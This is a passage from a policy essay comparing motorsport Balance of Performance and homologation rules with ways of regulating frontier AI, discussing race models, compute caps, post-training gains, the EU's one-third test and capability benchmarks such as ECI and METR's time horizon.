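| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a team that doesn't know it has a close rival has less reason to cut corners. Knowing more generally adds risk, but in the last row, where enmity is low and skill counts for little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. In the paper, more teams usually add to the danger, although the effect can reverse when teams know only their own capability.

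On this model, an authority running BoP would do harm both by narrowing the leads and by showing developers, through its handicaps, roughly where they stood.

How far the model applies depends on its assumptions, above all that somebody wins once and for all, which BoP is meant to prevent. In the formula, a handicap on capability raises risk by shrinking Δ, but taking away the reward for winning should lower risk by shrinking e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a remedy of the second kind, under which the winner would give up part of its gains. In racing, a handicap has both effects, since speed is worth little to a manufacturer except as a way to win. In AI, a handicap could easily have the first effect without the second. A regulator that kept developers level but left a huge prize for whoever broke away first would create the conditions Armstrong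 and colleagues warn about. Delay would make this worse, because Ferrari won half the races of 2025 before its handicap caught up with its performance, and an AI developer might need to win only once to gain a permanent lead.

Later work also questions the result on information. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up or pause at any time in response to what they see each other doing. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, and when the danger is high, only restraint can. In the restrained case, the leader advances a certain distance past the safety threshold and then pauses until the safeguards or its rival catch up. Whether being level is good or bad depends on how far the firms have advanced, because level firms both pause near the threshold but race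 if they are already far beyond it.

Secrecy is harmful in this model because a firm that can hide a new system until it goes on sale can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which gives it more reason to break the truce. This is a reasonable argument for an authority that measures firms' internal AI models, as a BoP authority would have to, but a weak one for the handicaps.

### Stag hunts and spent leads

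Whether developers need a rule to hold them back depends on what each would do if it knew the others were going slowly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* takes the usual view that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by rushing whatever the others do, so they all rush and end up worse off than if they had all gone slowly.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in 2026 that the situation may be closer to a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, so each does best to cooperate if he trusts the other to do the same, and otherwise settles for a hare.

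His example has two countries that could build superintelligence. If yours builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, but if humanity survives, your country shapes the world that follows. If the other country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between what the two countries want. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, winning may not be worth the 40 percentage points that rushing adds to the risk of extinction.

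We can calculate how much a country would have to care about winning for the dilemma to return. If extinction scores 0 and a world shaped by the country itself scores 1, rushing alone is worth 0.5. If a world shaped by the rival is worth v, and the value of a shared world is halfway between the two, mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Restraint is better unless v is below about 0.11, which means the country would have to consider the rival's world less than about a ninth as good as its own.

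These numbers are illustrative, and Carlsmith does not claim that restraint will happen unaided. A player who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush regardless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, finding that competitors may race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. This can happen if you expect your rival to build the system anyway and to be about as likely as you are to cause a disaster. The disaster is then equally likely whoever goes first, so its size does not affect the decision. Carlsmith's more hopeful case needs a rival who might hold back and some way of knowing that, which again favours measurement.

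Carlsmith also considers what a cautious developer can do alone. One option, which he calls "burning a lead", is for a developer that is ahead to slow down and spend the time on safety, without falling behind. In the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, the size of the leader's lead similarly limits its precautions. He acknowledges that a three-month lead allows only three months of this, and that if everyone is racing to get a lead they can burn later, nobody is likely to have much of one. Gan likewise finds that restraint by one lab achieves far less than a rule that binds them all.

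A developer with a lead can use it to pause, which is one of the few kinds of restraint that need nobody else's agreement. A parity rule would abolish that option, because the authority would handicap the leader and remove the margin that allowed it to pause. A developer that expected this would do better to exploit its lead at once. A careful regulator might exempt a leader that had already paused, but it would then be judging what developers do with their leads. The FIA makes no such judgement in BoP and doesn't consider why a car is fast.

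### What the AI workers asked for

People at AI companies have mostly been asking for control over the pace of AI development. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

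The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were particularly worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

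The statement's signers said that no lab could ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure", as Axios reports, and Nawarecki's manufacturers were in a similar position before 2021. But the remedy differs from BoP. A tool for pacing would act on all the leading developers together, and it could work perfectly even if one of them stayed a year ahead of the rest.

Governments have not yet supplied such a tool. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and does not address speed. Audits may still help, but perhaps less than hoped. In Gan's model, making every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, because the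 labs respond by racing harder.

### One tight rule for everyone

People in racing are also debating whether common rules could replace individual handicaps. The organisers plan to merge LMH and LMDh under a single rulebook in 2030. Ferrari's endurance racing head, Antonello Coletta, wants the new rules written tightly enough to reduce or eliminate BoP, according to Sportscar365's *Ferrari Calling for BoP to be Removed in 2030 Regulations* (2026). He told Mueller in November 2026 that his dream was to have no BoP, or at least very little. BMW's motorsport director, Andreas Roos, disagreed and called for BoP to be the "cornerstone" of the 2030 rules, according to a headline from the same month (Sportscar365's *Roos*).

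Sportscar365's *Ferrari “Surprised” Rivals Rejected Proposal to Scrap BoP* reports that Ferrari had already proposed abolishing BoP in 2025 and that every other manufacturer refused. Coletta found this odd because several of them had blamed BoP for their results all season. He suggested that they found it useful as an excuse after races, saying "Probably it's the best excuse on the Monday."

Ferrari took this position just after winning the championship, but it repeated the call in 2026, after a season in which it could not keep up with Toyota, as Endurance-Info's *Ferrari imagine un avenir sans BoP* (2026) observes. Short-term self-interest may therefore not fully explain its position, and Ferrari may expect to do well in an open contest over the long run.

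Toyota's technical director, David Floury, was one of the fiercest critics of BoP in 2025 but still voted to keep a milder form of it. He said many manufacturers had joined because of BoP, and removing it could make quite a few of them leave quickly, leaving Toyota to race without them as it had before.

Ferrari's wishes also conflict with each other. Coletta wants the 2030 cars to keep some differences, and *Ferrari to stay in WEC only if it can build entire car* reports that the company will remain only if it can keep building the whole car itself. The more freedom the rules leave, the more the cars will differ in speed, and the stronger the case for balancing them. The organisers have faced this problem before. They planned common limits for the Hypercar class in 2018 but had switched to BoP by the following summer.

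The two main reasons for preferring BoP apply poorly to AI risk. The first is that racing needs a full grid, so it has to help designs that fall short of the common limit. A regulator worried about catastrophe doesn't need to help slower developers catch up. A government might want parity to keep any one company from becoming too powerful, but competition law exists for that. The second reason is that BoP allows varied designs, but a ceiling on what a model can do allows them too, because developers can still build the model however they like.

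A common ceiling would also let a leader keep its lead below the limit and use it to work on safety. But the leader would reach the ceiling first and have to wait there, so for a while the rule would feel much like a handicap aimed at one company. Once the others caught up, the field would be level, at a capability the regulator had chosen because it believed the safeguards were adequate for it.

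Raising the ceiling would be the difficult step, because the developers would restart bunched together, like cars behind a safety car. They would have strong reason to hurry, and none would have a lead that let it slow down. Carlsmith's preferred form of restraint may help. He would keep the rules in force at each new level of development and let developers move to the next level only once they had met the safety standard for it. Developers would then restart at different times, as each showed that it was ready.

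## Fixing what is being regulated: frozen cars and changing models

An authority would base its limits on a test, whether it chose parity or a ceiling. It would then need some assurance that the developer was still running the tested system a month later. The FIA and ACO get that assurance by freezing the design of each car.

### How the organisers freeze a car

A Hypercar's drag and downforce must each fall between a fixed minimum and maximum, as Motor Sport's *Know your Le Mans Hypercar* explains, and the organisers kept the targets modest to slow the cars, cut costs and keep wind tunnel testing from determining every car's shape. On a chart of drag against downforce, the limits mark out an area called the aerodynamic window. Without BoP, every team would aim for the window's lower edge, where a car has the least drag allowed for its downforce, according to PMW's *Tech insight Le Mans Hypercar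 BoP analysis*. Some manufacturers accept more drag to make the car look like their road models, and BoP compensates them.

The organisers then record the car's bodywork with a three-dimensional scan, using spheres screwed to fixed points under the car as reference marks. The radius of each sphere must be within 0.15 mm of 18 mm, according to FIA's *Hypercar Technical Information* (2025). A team may line its wheel arches with a low-friction coating, but FIA's *Technical information for the Hypercar category* (2026) requires it to include pictures of the lining in the car's homologation document. The FIA (2025) also makes teams responsible for keeping the car within the rules throughout an event, and it treats presenting a car for inspection as a declaration that it complies.

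BoP depends on this stability because the calculation combines homologation data with lap times from earlier races. If a team could fit a better wing between Spa and Le Mans, both sets of data would be out of date.

*BMW unveils its 2026 Hypercar* (Villemant) describes the changes manufacturers can still make. Each manufacturer may homologate at most two cars between 2021 and the end of 2029. It can modify them as often as needed for safety, reliability, easier servicing or lower cost, or to replace a part that is no longer sold. To improve performance, it must use an "evo joker". It gets five of these up to the end of 2027 and at most two more for 2028 and 2029. For each one, it sends a file to the FIA and ACO, who decide whether to allow the change.

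In the second half of 2025, Toyota still had all five jokers, while Peugeot had none. Peugeot's original car, which had no rear wing, was a failure. The company had used its second homologation by the start of 2023, then used four jokers in 2024 and the last one at the start of 2025. Villemant concluded that Peugeot would have to wait until 2028 for another upgrade unless the organisers granted a dispensation or adjusted the rules. But *Peugeot to upgrade 9X8 Hypercar for 2027 WEC* (2026) reports that a revised car is coming in 2027, so the freeze seems to be somewhat flexible.

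The deadline also affects when manufacturers make changes. Ferrari wants to use its remaining jokers in time for 2027, according to *Ferrari planning overhaul of upgrades to 499P for WEC 2027* (2026). Sportscar365's *BMW Rules Out Evo Joker for 2027; Hints at 2028 Changes* (2026) reports that BMW has decided not to change its car for 2027 and is studying upgrades for 2028.

It isn't always obvious what counts as a performance upgrade. Cadillac used a joker to replace one of the three electronic control units in its car, which simplified the data and gave engineers a wider choice of set-ups. Alpine used a joker while fixing the engine failures that had put both its cars out of Le Mans in 2024.

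Alpine planned its next joker because the handicap had changed. It had designed its car with little drag and downforce so that it would be fast on the straights at Le Mans. The organisers then began to equalise top speeds. In return they gave the car more power at low speed, but it had too little downforce to use that power. "So we need to readjust," said Bruno Famin, who was Alpine's motorsport director before he joined the ACO.

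A change in the measuring equipment can put a car outside the permitted window even if the car stays the same. When the organisers moved their tests from a Swiss wind tunnel to the one in North Carolina, they made Ferrari shrink or remove several small aerodynamic surfaces to bring its car back inside the window. *Ferrari forced to make Hypercar aero changes after 2026 re-homologation* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that Ferrari had not asked for a joker and that the changes came from differences between the two tunnels. An AI regulator would have the same problem whenever it improved its tests, because a model's score could rise without any change to the model.

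The rules will become stricter in 2030. The aerodynamic window will shrink, and approval of a design will last at least five years, "with no performance evolution", according to ACO's *2026 24 Hours Of Le Mans* (2026). But Kilbey and O'Connell's *ACO, FIA and IMSA reveal ruleset for 2030 top-class prototypes* (2026) reports talks about exceptions for manufacturers that need an upgrade to be competitive. Five years is a long time even for a racing car, and it is longer in AI, where ChatGPT has existed for less than that.

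### What can change after a model's test

Freezing a model's parameters is easy enough, since they are only a file, but freezing what people can do with them is much harder. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2023) surveyed improvements made after the main training run and found that most raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The models it studied are now obsolete, but more recent results support the same conclusion.

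The developer can train the model further. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The difference of 0.56 is about as much as the best models improve in a year (0.55). Yet GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that post-training can be worth many months of progress.

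Outsiders can also fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. For *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 AI chips, and the model's score on a 30-question mathematics contest rose from 27% to 50%.

The same team then gave the model more inference compute. Whenever it was about to stop reasoning, their software inserted the word "Wait" instead, so that it continued. The score rose to 57%, but that is only two more correct answers, which could easily be luck. The small Qwen model is better evidence, since it matched o3-mini after researchers improved how it used inference compute.

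Scaffolding can have a large effect too. The ARC Prize foundation runs a test of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In December 2025 it reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself, at $0.81 per puzzle. A small company called Poetiq wrote software that had the model propose an answer, check it and try again, and the score rose to 54%, at $31 per puzzle. Part of the gain came from spending 38 times as much, but it required no action by Google and no change to the model's parameters. A regulator that had set a limit of 40% would have approved the model, and an outsider would then have pushed it well past the limit.

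Many copies of a model can also work together. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which one model splits up a question and passes the parts to several others. It beat a single model by 90% on the company's own research test. Single agents processed about four times as much text as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as much, so here too some of the gain probably came from extra inference compute.

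How much further extra copies can take a team depends on what the model is unable to do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats AI research as a large set of tasks that all need doing, of which AI can perform a share α. Even with unlimited copies, research output can't exceed

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff would achieve alone, where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value for σ of 0.61, the maximum is about 6 times the human output if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. On this model, a regulator could worry fairly little about the number of copies while AI had large gaps in its abilities, but the number would matter enormously once those gaps had nearly closed.

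Finally, the developer can replace the model without changing its name. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and a new version, still called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in October. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the June version scores 1.81 and the October version 1.97, a difference almost as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Anthropic announced this update, but if a developer made one quietly, the authority would keep applying a limit based on the old score.

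### Getting more from the same training compute

An authority might limit training compute instead because it is easier to measure than a finished model, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. For example, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. People usually call this algorithmic progress, though better training data may account for most of it.

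Ho and colleagues estimate the rate with a simple equation:

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimated value of k is 0.168, and b rises by an estimated 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

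If a cap on training compute held F fixed, the equation implies that the capability of the best models would still rise by about 0.3 a year, a little over half the actual rate of 0.55. The range around this estimate is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 a year.

Other estimates differ even more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several of the lower ones, including an older figure from the research group Epoch AI and a guess by Dario Amodei. In February 2026, the best guess of Epoch AI's Anson Ho was a tenfold improvement each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt frontier development, gives a much higher estimate of 60-fold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

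The last column below shows how much compute a developer would have needed at the start to match what a fixed cap allowed two years later.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Time for the compute needed to halve | Value of a fixed cap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (older) | 2.8× | 8 months | 8 times the cap |
| Amodei (2025) | 4× | 6 months | 16 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 4.6 months | 36 times |
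| Epoch AI (February 2026) | 10× | 3.6 months | 100 times |
| MIRI | 60× | 2 months | 3,600 times |

Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. MIRI looks at the cheapest model yet to reach each level, which may well come from a follower, while Ho and colleagues leave out models known to have learned from stronger ones. A regulator worried about how soon a dangerous capability will become cheap should probably give more weight to MIRI's measure.

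A cap might work better than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the measured progress may come from using more compute, because some innovations help large models more than small ones. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in one small experiment and 26 times less at 30 times the scale. If that pattern holds at the frontier, limiting compute would also slow algorithmic progress. But applying these experiments to large models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so a regulator should not count on a cap to slow algorithmic progress.

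### How a leader's gains reach its rivals

Followers can also catch up by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capability and needed 3% of the training compute. Similarly, the *s1* model was trained on 1,000 examples with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini.

Claims about how much compute distillation saves need care. A 2025 report said that one form, in which the teacher grades the student's own answers, was 50 to 100 times as compute-efficient as reinforcement learning. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) notes that this figure came from a 7- to 10-fold reduction in training steps, and that the report did not give separate chip-hours or running times for the two methods.

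Distillation can also give uneven results. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) compared it with ordinary fine-tuning for models of three sizes. At the middle size, 7 billion parameters, the distilled model scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned one on school mathematics (76 against 74) but much lower on general knowledge (55 against 69). A rival may therefore gain a particular skill cheaply without catching up in others.

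A Hypercar team that copies a rival's bodywork must use a joker to race with it. In AI, anyone who can buy access to the leader's model can start training their own model on its outputs the same day. This practice, called distillation, helps an authority that wants parity by closing some of the gap without intervention. But it makes a ceiling harder to enforce, because restricting the leader's model later does not remove what other models have already learned from it.

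### Weights that nobody can recall

The organisers can add 20 kg to a Ferrari before the next race because the car has to come back for inspection. People who download an open-weight model never have to bring it back. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. The parameters of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running a frontier model takes only a few chips, even though training it may take 10,000 or 100,000.

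Keeping a model private doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Barnett argues that once other governments know a model exists, it may be impossible to prove to them that every copy is gone, even if it is. On this view, it is safer not to train such a model.

An authority could therefore handicap an open-weight model only once, before release, and could not keep adjusting the handicap as the WEC does. It could order the developer to slow down the version it hosts, but users would switch to a copy. The authority would also have to guess how much outsiders would improve the model over the following years, and *s1* improved one with only 26 minutes of training. It would have to include a generous margin in any limit from the start or forbid the release.

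### Models that help to build their successors

Unlike a Hypercar, an AI model can help design its successor. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, as Tadepalli notes. But each company publishes different statistics, and it is unclear whether these are the ones that matter most for forecasting.

Epoch AI found signs that development of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has sped up. Contributors added code that would normally take very high effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later.

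A regulator needs to know whether this is self-reinforcing. Tadepalli finds that progress would keep accelerating without extra chips or staff only if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles both the amount of research that the same chips can do and the maximum output that the remaining human tasks allow. The central estimates are 1.07 doublings for the first and 3.45 for the second, so the first condition is barely met. Both ranges extend well below 1, and acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations.

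That probability is close to even, and it applies to a simplified model. Tadepalli leaves out the possibility that developers run short of compute for experiments or training, and another report on Epoch AI's list argues that it may be hard to divide up and recombine the work of millions of automated researchers. Still, even a weaker feedback loop would undermine the BoP calculation. Racing organisers can assume that last month's gap between two cars is a fair guide to next month's. But if the leading AI model speeds up its developer's research, the gap may have grown by the time the handicap takes effect.

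A handicap could make this worse. If the authority restricted sales of the leading model, the developer could use the spare chips for research.

### Approving a whole configuration

An authority could address some of these problems by approving a complete configuration instead of a model alone. The developer would submit the model's parameters, scaffolding and tools, along with an inference budget that limits how much computing the system can use on a task. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, would identify the parameters and change if even one of them were altered. The authority would test the whole configuration, and any change would need fresh approval.

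This is quite close to homologation, and much of the racing rulebook would carry over. Developers could fix security flaws freely but would have to use a joker to upgrade capability. Offering a system to customers would count as a declaration that it matched the approved version, so an undisclosed update would be a breach. Inspectors could prove the breach by checking what was running, much as the FIA monitors each car's energy use live through sensors on its driveshafts.

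The main weakness is that customers write much of the scaffolding. Google could have submitted Gemini 3 Pro with its own tools, and Poetiq would still have scored 54% with it. The authority could test each model with the best software available and leave a margin, but somebody would eventually write better software. Customers could get around an inference budget by splitting a large job into small ones or using several accounts. The budget would therefore have to cover everything a customer did, and developers would need to know who their customers were.

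Rationing upgrades might also lead a developer with only a few jokers to save up its improvements and release them together, as Peugeot did in 2024. The authority would then have fewer but bigger jumps to assess, and big jumps are probably more dangerous than small ones. But if the authority allowed frequent small changes, it would have to test almost constantly.

Configuration approval also makes little sense inside a developer's laboratory, where researchers constantly alter models. That is a serious gap if internal models are the ones that speed up research. The authority would need another kind of limit there.

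### The European Union's one-third test

The EU already has a test for when a modified model counts as a new one. It appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act. The test is meant to decide who is legally responsible for a general-purpose model rather than to limit capabilities, but the difficulty is much the same.

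A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the original developer does to it afterwards, even after release, is part of the same model. So GPT-5 with a year of extra post-training would still be GPT-5. The Commission does take such changes into account, since developers of the most capable models have to assess the risks continuously. But the changes don't need a new approval, because the Act doesn't require approval in the first place.

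Anyone else who modifies the model becomes responsible for the result only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Its *General FAQ* states this as a firm cut-off, but the guidelines call it an "indicative criterion", which leaves room for exceptions.

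The fine-tuning that produced *s1* nearly doubled the original model's score in the mathematics contest, but it used less than a forty-thousandth of the computation needed to meet the one-third threshold. Sixteen chips running for 26 minutes can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations. Alibaba trained the original model on about 18 trillion word fragments, which works out at roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and a third of that is about 1.2 × 10^24. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

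The fallback rule, which applies when the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, also has an odd effect. For a model in the top risk category, it sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations, a modifier who knew this could use up to 10^26 before becoming responsible, but one who didn't would reach the limit at 3.3 × 10^24, which is 30 times lower.

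The two approaches would handle the main kinds of change as follows:

| Change | EU rules | Approved configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Further training by the developer | Same model, with continuing risk assessment for the most capable | Caught, because the fingerprint changes |
| Fine-tuning by others | Normally caught only above a third of the original compute | Caught on the developer's servers, missed on downloaded copies |
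| New scaffolding or tools | Missed by the compute test | Caught in the developer's product, mostly missed in customers' software |
| More inference compute | Missed by the compute test | Caught if the developer tracks each customer's total |
| Many copies working together | Missed by the compute test | Caught if the budget covers all the copies |
| Unannounced update | Same model | Caught if inspectors can check what is running |
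| Distillation by a rival | Not a modification of the leader's model | Missed until the rival submits its own model |

A compute test is a poor way to detect changes in capability, because the changes that use the least compute can be among the most effective. Configuration approval works better, but only while the developer controls the computers that run the model. Even then, the authority would have to retest approved systems regularly with the latest scaffolding, because their capability can rise after approval even if the developer changes nothing.

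## Measuring performance: lap times and AI capability scores

Even if a developer's system stayed exactly as approved, the authority would still need a way to score it against its rivals. Racing has an unusually good measure. Every car's lap time is in seconds, a scale with a true zero, so it makes sense to call one car 0.4% slower than another. Each car also sets a new time every few minutes, on the same track and in much the same weather as its rivals.

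Lap time is also close to what decides the race, because the winner is the car that goes furthest in a fixed time. A car that was 0.4% slower than another on every lap at Le Mans would lose almost six minutes over 24 hours, which is more than a lap and a half. A circuit also remains a useful test as cars improve, because lap times distinguish the cars just as well if they all become two seconds quicker.

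### What lap times missed at Austin

Toyota's race at Austin in 2024 shows the limits of even this measure. Its heavy, underpowered car finished second without overtaking a direct rival on the track, and Villemant writes that its drivers could no longer defend their positions there either. Villemant recounts that the car had started sixth and was surprisingly on course to win for a time. It took the lead through bold strategy, particularly the "undercut", in which a car stops for fresh tyres before the car ahead, laps faster while its rival is still on worn ones, and is in front once the rival has stopped.

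The organisers now equalise top speeds too, and Villemant fears the opposite problem, where cars matched on everything run in a pack and nobody can overtake. The Toyota's lap times were a fair guide to its result, though nobody could have told from them how hard the car would be to race.

AI models differ in many more ways than cars do, and no single test measures what people want from a model as well as lap time measures a car's ability to win a race.

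### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers report results on different benchmarks, and each benchmark stops being useful once the best models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses both problems by placing models and benchmarks on one scale, using an approach that Ho and colleagues developed. The approach borrows item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

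The equation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, meaning how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. A computer takes all the available scores and looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best.

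Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, the ARC Prize foundation's visual puzzles. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. The last two rows of the table below apply Epoch AI's equation to two recent models.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
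| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 164 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 82% | 98% |
| 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 84% | 99% |

ARC-AGI is the more precise test for models scoring around 145, but it barely distinguishes the two recent models. An authority would therefore have to keep finding harder tests just to measure the leading models as precisely as before.

Epoch AI calculates a range of plausible scores for each model and publishes the average, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true score if the statistical model is right. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. Epoch AI only includes models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%.

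The index would pose two difficulties for a regulator. Epoch recalculates all the scores together when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Under BoP, a developer's handicap could change because a rival released a model. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks. Epoch has some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the gap between open and private models is larger than it looks.

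### How METR's time horizon differs

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure more like a lap time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones. METR fits a curve to the results, and the model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a horizon of 719 minutes.

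The minutes are the time a person would need, and the model may be much faster or slower. Measuring in human time makes the result easy to picture, and unlike the ECI, the scale has a true zero. But the measured length of a task depends on whom METR times. METR's own engineers finished maintenance tasks from its codebase about ten times faster than the outside professionals it had hired.

The two measures also grow differently. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If two models were 10 points apart, the higher-scoring model's time horizon would therefore be about four times as long.

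### Would a 0.4% window mean anything?

Three leading models have similar general scores. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two now have successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which roughly tie at the top.

A percentage of an ECI score means nothing, because Epoch chose 130 and 150 only to give convenient numbers. Applied literally, racing's 2024 window, 0.4% from edge to edge, would be 0.66 points wide at an ECI of 166. If Epoch had chosen 1,030 and 1,050, GPT-6 Astra would score 1,066 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,062, and both would fit inside a 0.4% window. With 30 and 50, the same two models would score 66 and 62 and be about 6% apart.

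The authority could avoid this by defining its window in points, but a window of 0.66 points would be far too narrow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the current scale and were about 0.7 to 0.8 apart on Ho and colleagues' original one. The best models gained 0.55 a year on the original scale, or about 13 to 16 points a year on the current one, so the window would cover only two or three weeks of progress. Developers would move in and out of it depending on when they released their models.

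The benchmarks are also too noisy. Epoch starts by assuming that, for a model that gets half the answers right, scores on a typical benchmark scatter by about 10 percentage points around the prediction. It then uses the data to adjust this figure for each benchmark. With that much scatter, one benchmark that separates models as sharply as ARC-AGI would measure a model's capability score to within about 2 points either way, and the true score would fall outside that range about a third of the time. Measuring the score to within 0.33 points with 95% confidence would take roughly 130 such benchmarks, all at the right difficulty and with unrelated errors, but Ho and colleagues had only 38 benchmarks in total.

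A window several points wide would be easier to defend statistically, but all three of Lee's models would fit inside a five-point window, so a parity rule would never be triggered.

Percentages do make sense for a time horizon, and 0.4% of 719 minutes is about three minutes. But METR has few tasks long enough to test the best models, so its estimates for them are very uncertain and might be wrong by hours. Nobody could enforce a three-minute limit with estimates that imprecise.

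### Lewis's argument about scales

More benchmarks would reduce the noise but might not solve a deeper problem. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that AI capability has no good interval scale, meaning a scale on which every step is the same size. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as going from 20°C to 21°C.

Lewis separates two steps in any measurement of this kind. A test score has to reflect the thing tested, such as skill at answering mathematics questions, and that skill has to reflect what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. If either relationship is imprecise, the ranking will usually still be correct. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at the subject than someone who gets 4, but it would be silly to call that person 50% better.

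Epoch AI maintains that the ECI is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the size of the steps comes from the S-shaped curve in the equation, which Epoch chose by convention. Other curves would fit the scores about as well and give different steps. He considers this fairly minor by itself. He is more worried by the assumption that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark, because people design benchmarks to separate current models. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones. AI progress seemed to speed up in 2024 on both the ECI and METR's measure, and Lewis suspects that the new benchmarks caused part of this apparent acceleration.

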